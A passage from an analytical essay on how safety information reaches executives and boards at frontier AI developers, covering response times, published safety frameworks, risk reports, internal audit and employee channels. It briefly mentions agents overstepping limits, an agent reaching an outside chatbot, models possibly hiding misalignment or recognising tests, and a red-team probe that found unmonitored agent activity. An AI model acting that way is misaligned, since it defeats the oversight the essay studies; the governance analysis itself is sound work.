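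Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and propose that every organisation eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in stable surroundings. They support this with a computer simulation, so their evidence depends on the assumptions they put into it.

A company can shorten the chain by giving each manager more subordinates. With ten subordinates per manager, 100 workers need three levels, and with five they need four. But a manager with ten subordinates has less time for each, so more information may get lost at each step, and the shorter chain can lose either more or less information overall.

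It can also add connections. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates firms with 3 to 11 levels to examine several remedies, including dual hierarchies, in which two chains of command run side by side. In the pass-on model, a second, independent chain with the same odds would raise the board's chance of hearing a warning from 51 to 76 percent. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives Williamson's effect from a theory of influence in networks and finds that ties between people at the same level may limit the effect, provided superiors keep their influence over their immediate subordinates.

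### Enough time to act

A warning that arrives intact can still arrive too late. Somebody or something has to detect the problem, interpret it, escalate it, decide what to do and act. Separation is safe only if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>interpret</sub> + *t*<sub>escalate</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *T*

where *T* is the time from the start of the problem until the harm is irreversible. The table compares two arrangements for stopping a misbehaving agent. All the numbers are invented.

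| Step | Minutes if the reviewer may stop the agent | Minutes if an executive must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 15 |
| Interpretation | 20 | 20 |
| Escalation | 0 | 60 |
| Decision | 5 | 45 |
| Action | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

If the harm becomes irreversible after 90 minutes, the reviewer can prevent it and the executive can't, however good the executive's judgement is. The authority to stop an agent should therefore sit low enough in the organisation that the total response time is shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible. OpenAI took almost three hours to shut down the run in which its agent reached an outside chatbot, which is fast enough for harm that builds up over a day but too slow for harm that is complete in an hour.

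A company should base these times on how long the steps take on a bad night rather than an average afternoon. If each of the five steps stays within its planned time on 90 percent of occasions, independently of the others, all five do so on only 59 percent. A company can also reduce the damage a slow response does, for example by keeping agents' changes in a separate copy of the system for a day.

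Chin and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the room still gets cold if the heater's settings never allow full power. Similarly, a reviewer may have software that can stop any agent but need an executive's approval to use it. The company's response then takes 150 minutes instead of the 50 it has on paper.

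### Losing control at one level but not another

A failure at a low level can stay there if the company responds in time. Chin and colleagues argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense belongs to a particular person or group and applies to goals at a particular level.

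Higher goals usually depend on lower ones, but people can often replace a lower goal that fails. A job applicant rejected by one employer still controls the job search because they can apply elsewhere. Similarly, a company whose agent oversteps its limits during a test has lost control of that session but can still control whether it releases an unsafe model, provided that someone notices and the damage doesn't spread.

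Chin and colleagues add the condition that lower-level goals must be sufficiently aligned with those above, and with each other where they overlap. The delivery company's bonuses, for instance, bring its drivers' goals closer to its own. But a bonus for meeting a delivery target could lead a driver to skip a brake check, so the company has to reward safe driving as well.

Alignment can fail because nobody has stated the higher goal clearly, because goals drift apart over time, or because people pursue a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal. For example, a manager who judges reviewers by how many flags they close gives them a reason to close doubtful ones, and might then mistake the shrinking backlog for progress.

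Besides aligned goals, each level needs a working control loop, enough capacity to respond, and the ability to change its goals when they fail. Chin and colleagues accept that some lower-level goals are critical to the higher-level ones.

Their argument is most reassuring when failures are independent. Copies of the same AI model may share a fault, which could cause failures in many sessions at once. After a contained incident, the board should therefore ask whether anyone has checked other sessions for the same cause.

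### A numerical limit on releasing a model

These conditions hold fairly well for a numerical limit on releasing a model. Suppose a board forbids public release of any model that can solve more than 20 percent of a certain kind of hacking exercise, unless the board has approved extra safeguards. A separate team tests each model on 200 such exercises. The research team may train the model however it likes.

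Manheim and Homewood explain that control requires either limits set beforehand or a person who judges in real time. Fuel injector pumps work too fast for human oversight, so their designers must build the limits in, which they can do because the system is simple and well understood. A release limit can't be as complete, but the board can at least specify which model version to test, with which tools and with how many attempts.

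The board also has to allow for chance. Suppose the model solves 36 of the 200 exercises, or 18 percent. If the exercises are a random sample of their kind, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13 to 23 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the result doesn't show that the model is under the 20 percent limit. For a score of 15 percent, the range ends just below 20. The board could let managers release any model that scores below 15 percent, decide cases between 15 and 20 itself, and apply the ban above 20.

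This also reserves the directors' attention for decisions that need their judgment. Manheim and Homewood warn that having a person merely approve an outcome that a computation has already determined gives only the appearance of human oversight. Requiring the board to sign off on a model that scored 5 percent would add very little oversight.

The rule also meets the other conditions. A company releases few models in a year, so exceptions won't overwhelm the board. The test produces a measurable result before public release, and the company can postpone the release while directors deliberate, so a slow decision costs the company money but doesn't reduce safety.

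A lost message is also less dangerous if the rule requires a written test result before release, because it delays the launch. Under ordinary management by exception, it would let the activity continue. A careless or flattering summary could still mislead the board, so directors should be able to see the original results.

Alignment is the weakest condition. The score is a proxy for danger, and a research team with a launch date has a reason to prefer settings that lower it, such as few attempts or poor tools, so a separate team should choose and run the test. Even then, exercises written for last year's model may miss what a new one can do. Manheim and Homewood point out that preset limits stop working if the context changes. The board has no formula for detecting this, so someone has to judge when the test is out of date.

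The limit also covers only public release. If engineers already use the model inside the company, it can do harm before anyone has calculated its score, and postponing the launch won't prevent that.

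## How safety information reaches executives and the board

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes who handles test results as they move up the company. In all three, executives or internal councils normally make the decisions, and the board at most oversees them.

### From the test to the board

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing its models every three to six months. If a test shows that a new model can automate far more AI research than its predecessor, that finding goes into the report. Internal experts assess the risk and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then read the draft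 and the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model.

After making their decision, the two executives must "promptly" send it, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with the right to elect a majority of the board. Including the comments is a strength, because an objection can reach the directors even if the executives rejected it. But directors who agree with the objection then have to overturn a decision, which is harder than withholding approval.

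The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, meaning that Anthropic argues its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the argument played a major role. The rule on redactions is better here, since the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare a report "significantly redacted". Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Letting any of the same four call for board approval would partly answer the first question.

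Risk Reports also follow their own calendar rather than the release schedule. A report may describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but it may not make that determination until well after internal use begins.

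Between reports, the policy guarantees the trust regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) added this requirement only in April. The board's guaranteed updates are narrower and mostly concern possible breaches of the policy, though the directors may well get more in practice. Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing describes a board safety and risk committee, but the policy's reporting steps mention only the full board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

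Anthropic seems not to have revised the policy since July, but in its amended filing of 10 November it treats the policy's threshold for a "highly capable" model as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. A model crosses this threshold by automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, called it a very high bar. If the threshold has been reached, a significantly redacted Risk Report on such a model now needs a full outside review. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may receive the report up to a week after the board does, so the directors will probably see the company's own case well before the reviewers' comments. Anthropic says it will try to reverse this order.

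Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff summarise a model's tests in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also describe its protections in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends the safeguards the model needs. The chief executive or a delegate can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand more information, and the board can reverse them.

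OpenAI (2025) gives this committee oversight of major model releases. When Delaware's Attorney General decided in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, she recorded that the committee belongs to the nonprofit parent and can halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's policy doesn't give its board such an explicit power. But OpenAI's committee still depends on the executives' account of the tests unless it asks for the original results. The procedure may change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

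Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Staff then draw up a response plan, and a corporate body approves it. The February 2025 version listed several bodies that could do this, including an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google. If the model has reached the capability, the company writes a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. The September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. The framework describes no report to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Google DeepMind could follow the published procedure without a finding ever leaving the councils.

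### How a risk report turns evidence into a verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what executives and directors are given to read. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The company's policy requires each report to set out the evidence on the models' capabilities and behavior, the safeguards, and the remaining risk for each threat. Each report must end with an overall rating and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk.

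The part on misalignment in high-stakes settings runs to almost 60 pages before its appendix, and its rating depends on eight claims. The third is that unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic separately rates four kinds of evidence for this claim. Experience with earlier models and tests of the finished models each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question each support "somewhat unlikely".

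Four moderate assurances can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a one in five chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each of the other three results is twice as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the three results are independent, each halves the odds, bringing them to 1 to 32, a chance of 3 percent. If a common flaw makes the three count as only one, the odds are 1 to 8, a chance of 11 percent. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could be such a flaw.

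A director who reads only the risk ratings would miss changes in the developer's confidence in them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The risk from automated research was also rated "low", but Anthropic expressed noticeably less confidence in that rating because its models now do too well on its best tests for the scores to mean much. A summary table in Anthropic's February report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 reduces the overall assessment to "Very low but not negligible".

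Such phrases also make it hard to say when the company has exceeded a limit. A board could compare an estimate with the kind of risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues propose, but it can't do the same with "low" unless somebody has defined the word. The misalignment case at least lays out its reasoning step by step. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Anthropic's cases on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons are less formal.

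A board summary should include the claims with the weakest support and explain why each could be wrong. For the August report, two pages would probably be enough.

### Staff surveys and AI-made ratings

When tests become too easy for a model, developers have to rely on other evidence. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the autonomy tests were already too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it some unpublished material for the review.

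METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The sample size alone is a serious limit. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, up to 17 percent of their colleagues could disagree, at 95 percent confidence.

People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, and a larger sample would not fix that. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there's no obvious reason why people's judgement of them would have. Staff opinion is still worth collecting, since people who use a model every day notice failures that tests miss, but it shouldn't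 be the main basis for a safety decision.

In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summed up METR's position on the risk report as questioning its methodology but affirming that the risk is low. A weak method that produced a correct rating this time may produce a wrong one next time, so the board should hear about the weakness even if nobody disputes the rating.

AI models also produce some of the evidence. The August report disclosed that a wrong setting had switched off the filters for dangerous biological content in 133 million chats by contractors, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of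 these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The finding about 133 million chats depends on one model having picked the right 92 for people to read. Using a model was sensible because no team could have read them all. But reading flagged transcripts only shows how often the model raised a false alarm. To find out how often it missed something, Anthropic would need to plant known harmful messages among the chats or have people read a sample that the model did not flag. The board should receive that miss rate along with the finding.

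Claude also reviewed the misalignment assessment itself, and the August report devotes a section to this review. An AI reviewer is inexpensive and thorough, and its objections are useful whatever its motives because people can check them. Its approval is much weaker evidence when the question is whether models like it are hiding something. Anthropic's policy addresses the general danger by recommending that, when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, the standards of evidence be very high and allow for manipulation by those systems.

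### Scoring the published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from the risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues. The governance criteria include a system that passes risk data to senior management and the board, a board committee or similar body that oversees risk, and internal and external audit.

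Overall scores were low, ranging from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18. The scorers calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent. On governance, it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20, the widest gap in the study. Governance is perhaps the easiest part to improve, because companies can copy reporting lines and audit functions from banks or airlines, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks.

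Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it documents a similar position, and only three other companies, including Microsoft, mentioned anything close. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

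These scores measure what companies publish, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly, and one that ignored its own framework could score well. The study also mainly checks whether a commitment exists and does much less to assess its quality. Two of the scorers, Campos and Papadatos, helped write the framework behind the criteria, so the scores partly reflect how closely companies agree with the scorers' own views. The results are already dated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. They are good evidence that outsiders can't tell from the frameworks how a board would learn of a problem, but weak evidence that the board wouldn't learn of it.

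### What laws and agreements require

Governments have begun to turn some of these voluntary arrangements into duties, though mostly by asking for information themselves.

| Rule | What it asks of the company | Who receives information | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level and provide the resources for it | The body that supervises management; the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
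| California's SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risk from internal use as well as from release | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Law since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | A state office | Law from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The board committee | Voluntary and unenforceable |

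The EU Code comes closest to prescribing how information should move inside a company. It divides responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate among the supervisory body, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external assurance providers. The people responsible must have the staff, money, computing power and information they need. All three developers have signed the Code. However, a company can satisfy much of this with an organisation chart, and the Code doesn't specify which test results the supervisory body must see or how soon.

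SB 53 is strongest on internal use, which limits on public release don't cover. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and send the state a summary of these assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law demands less reporting to directors, explicitly requiring only a quarterly account of what employees have disclosed through an anonymous channel.

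SB 53 fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic's policy says that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Mowshowitz lists several complaints, including one from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. If the reporting steps described above appear only in the voluntary documents, a developer could probably skip one without breaking the law.

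New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Its 72-hour deadline for telling the state about an incident may improve internal reporting more than its framework requirement does, because a company can meet the deadline only if the reviewer can quickly reach somebody who can sign the report.

Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for a board committee, which changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI because they already have one. It could matter more at Google, where reporting under the published framework stops at internal councils. The accord isn't binding, so its effect depends on what the companies choose to do.

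Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a much stricter law. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step. That would fix the timing problem in Anthropic's own policy, under which the report on an internal model can come weeks after the company starts using it.

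### The duty of Delaware directors

Corporate law in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to keep themselves informed. No AI framework mentions this duty, which the Court of Chancery set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

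Courts rarely let shareholders' claims of failed board oversight proceed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, and it concerned safety information that apparently never reached the board. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. Managers received test results showing listeria in its plants, but the board's minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors. In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people. The company argued that it had followed food-safety rules and that managers had discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board itself had to try to monitor food safety because it was central to the business. According to the shareholder's complaint, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it to the board and no regular time for the board to discuss it. The court let the case go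 ahead without deciding whether the directors were liable, and the parties settled.

The duty applies to all three developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its place of incorporation, and OpenAI's operating company and Alphabet are also Delaware companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' profits. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that this form gives directors more freedom in striking the balance. They must still know what the company is doing. For a company that sells little besides AI models, dangerous behaviour by those models is a central risk, much as listeria is for an ice-cream maker. The comparison is weaker for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

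In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty similar to the board's within their own areas, including a duty to report serious warnings upward. A Responsible Scaling Officer who kept an alarming test result from the board could therefore be personally liable if a shareholder proved bad faith.

But even a weak reporting system can satisfy *Caremark*. A board with a safety committee, a regular place for safety on its agenda and a quarterly report would almost certainly meet the duty, even if every report summarized the evidence badly. Courts also apply the duty more readily to breaches of law than to business risks, so until recently it was doubtful whether the duty covered AI safety. Statutes such as SB 53 make a *Caremark* claim about AI safety easier, because a developer that misjudges internal risk may now also be breaking the law.

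The remedy is also limited because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, after the damage, for losses to the company rather than to the public. Still, most shareholders can bring such a claim, whereas the terms of Anthropic's trust are much harder to enforce. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce them only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined class of votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expects, such a stake would cost on the order of $100 billion.

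Shareholders who suspect a failure usually start by requesting the company's records. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, they can usually get only formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received. A safety warning that never reached the board will usually be missing from those documents, and in *Marchand* the shareholder used that kind of absence as evidence that the board had failed to oversee safety.

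## Channels that bypass line management

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from the executives they oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives run the activities that create it and know far more about them. Non-executive directors also work part-time, and executives may tell them only what the directors seem to want to hear. A company can make its board less dependent on executives by adding other sources of information, such as internal and external auditors, a confidential channel for employees, and outside experts who work inside the company.

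### How bad news goes missing

Managers can keep bad news from a board without lying. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on patterns from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and distinguishes four types of practice. A company can influence what research people do, control who sees the results, shape how far others trust those results, or avoid acknowledging the risk.

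In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty to settle American regulators' claims that it had withheld evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The evidence included a 1981 finding that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her unborn child. Tobacco companies also worked to weaken evidence that was already public, and an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was the company's product.

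In an AI developer, the same practices could be much smaller and look reasonable. A research lead might decide that a test for a dangerous capability can wait until the next model, so there is no result to report. A bad result might stay in the team's chat channel because it is "preliminary". Someone might object that a test the model failed was unrealistic, which is true, but the tests it passed were equally unrealistic. A manager who knows that crossing a threshold would mean a costly pause might never conclude that the model has crossed it. Schuett points out that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people building it, and that a possible pause gives everyone involved a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

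A lot of information is also lost without anyone having a motive to withhold it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives some ordinary causes: two teams each assume that the other is handling a risk, nobody is responsible for a diffuse one, or the person filling in a risk register writes on the wrong line. Growth makes this worse, because 20 teams form 190 pairs that could misunderstand each other in this way and 40 teams form 780, though most pairs have little to do with each other. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can depart from established processes and reporting lines long before the next audit.

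Warnings can be lost without anyone intending to hide them. At Anthropic, 133 million chats went unfiltered while logging was also off, so nobody had any bad news to withhold. More warnings are probably lost through haste and confusion than through concealment, if only because haste and confusion require no motive, but nobody has counted how many are lost each way.

The remedy depends on the cause. A confidential channel helps an employee who knows about a problem but can't get anyone to listen. If nobody has noticed the problem, the channel doesn't help, and the company has to send someone to look for it.

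### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks day to day. In an AI developer, these are the research and product teams, up to the executives who lead them. The second line, usually risk, legal and compliance staff, gives the first line expert help but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, normally to its audit committee. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from all three.

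The board receives a chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are and a report from the head of internal audit on how far to trust that assessment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer position blurs these roles. The officer judges whether a risk assessment is adequate, which is typical second-line work, but also decides with the chief executive what to do with the model. That makes it hard for the officer to challenge the decision, so the board has a greater need for a third line.

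The model spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample is small, however, and managers may simply feel safer after an audit.

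Critics of the model argue that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, and that people in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line shows them. Suppose each line would catch 80 percent of problems on its own. If all three look independently, only 0.8 percent of problems escape. But if the second line and the auditors in the third work entirely from the first line's reports, they will miss whatever it missed, and at least 20 percent escape.

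### What an internal auditor would do

An obvious job for an internal auditor is to check a sample of transcripts against what management has told the board. Schuett suggests several others. Auditors could examine how the company chooses which capabilities to test for, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could hire an outside team to attack the company's security. They could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only meets its formal requirements.

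When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer seemed to have its own internal audit function. Alphabet had one, but he thought audit teams at big technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 still received a score of zero for internal audit.

Gomez and colleagues discuss the choices a developer would face in setting one up, starting with what to audit. Auditing the model, such as by checking whether its capability tests are valid, gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and the findings go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, stay valid for longer. Governance audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They are the cheapest because they rely mostly on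 interviews and documents, but they can miss technical problems. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

An audit of whether warnings reach the board should probably cover systems and governance together. An auditor could take thirty flags from the past quarter and trace each one upward until it stops. That would show who closed it, what they knew, and whether the summary that was passed further up still described the same event.

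A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and already work within its security, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it may also want to sell the developer other services, and the developer has to share more sensitive material with it. The online bank Monzo began with an outside firm in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists as needed and can limit the most sensitive material to a few employees.

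Deciding how often to audit is harder. Companies normally audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company could release three models before an annual audit revisits a finding. They recommend auditing more often for the highest-risk areas and after serious incidents, but not everywhere, because every audit takes time from the teams that do the safety work. A rapid review of one urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the gap between releases. Software can check some controls continuously, but someone has to verify that it works.

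The last choice is what auditors may see. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, but the records may include model weights that a thief could use to cause a catastrophe. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to share, but they show what the company intends rather than what people do, which auditors can learn from interviews and incident records. At Boeing, audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow the written procedures for the 737 MAX. Logs and test results give direct evidence of how technical controls perform. A developer can protect such material by letting auditors read it in a secure room or for a limited time. If it still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance.

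### The limits of internal audit

Schuett names three limits. The first is that audits take up senior people's time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and added weeks or months. He thinks audits are still worthwhile, partly because rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

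The second limit is capture. Internal auditors are formally independent of senior management, but executives often find informal ways to influence them. Studies in other industries describe auditors who side with management instead of monitoring it. The board can make capture harder by deciding who heads audit, what they are paid and whether they are dismissed. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to have no incentives tied to releasing models. This is difficult if the company pays auditors partly in shares, because they then lose money whenever a finding delays a profitable product.

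The third is that the benefits depend on particular people being able and willing to find problems, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. The shortage also makes capture easier, because an auditor who doesn't understand a monitoring system has to rely on the engineer who built it to explain it.

His remedy for capture is to add outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 (2026) moves in this direction by requiring large frontier AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Executives have less day-to-day influence over an outside firm, although they may still choose and pay it. The audit also covers only compliance,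 so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The board would still need someone to judge whether the framework is good enough.

### Channels for employees

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking behaviour in a model, while the research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire anyone who objects. He proposes internal audit as a contact point for such employees, though he admits this is not its typical role. Internal auditors don't report to the research lead, can take the matter to the board, and can advise the engineer on protection. Because they are part of the company, the engineer can also show them confidential material that might be dangerous to publish.

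California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Certain employees must be able to use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

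The channel bypasses middle managers more than it bypasses executives. The chief executive and other officers are entitled to the same disclosures as the board, with a sensible exception for when the employee has accused them. Anonymity may also give the employee little protection if only four people worked on the test in question.

A disclosure that just misses one quarterly report could also wait three months for the next, about as long as the gap between models that Gomez and colleagues describe. The law does not prevent a company from telling its directors the same day, and the company should do so if the disclosure is urgent.

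The law covers a narrow range of problems and people. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A forgotten permission exception would rarely qualify on its own. The employee might do better to argue that the company broke its published safety framework, which can itself be a violation. The channel is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the storage team who notices that an agent has changed a setting may have no right to use it. A developer that wants to hear about such problems should open its channel to everyone, including contractors.

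SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing these employees for taking such concerns to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. This gives the company a reason to take the internal channel seriously, because an employee who gets no answer can report the concern to the government.

### Embedded assessors

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose another channel, the embedded assessor, who comes from an independent organisation but has much the same access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and documents. The assessor usually works at a desk in the developer's offices. Other industries already do this. American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and bank examiners are continuously present at the largest banks.

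Frontier AI developers have tried it twice. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring internal agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that METR said was far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another was a bug that left some agent activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

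That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public.

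A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for escalation:

| Where a serious finding goes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed route | The developer takes on no new commitments, so it is more likely to take part | The finding may not reach anyone senior, and assessors have nowhere to turn if the response is poor |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person is accountable, and the finding leaves the team under review | That person may have reasons to play it down, or too little authority to act |
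| The board or another independent oversight body | Directors can step in if management doesn't respond properly | Someone has to define "serious", and the body has to be independent and powerful enough |
| A government body | Officials may be able to investigate and order changes when the company won't | Legal and reputational risks rise, so developers may refuse to take part |

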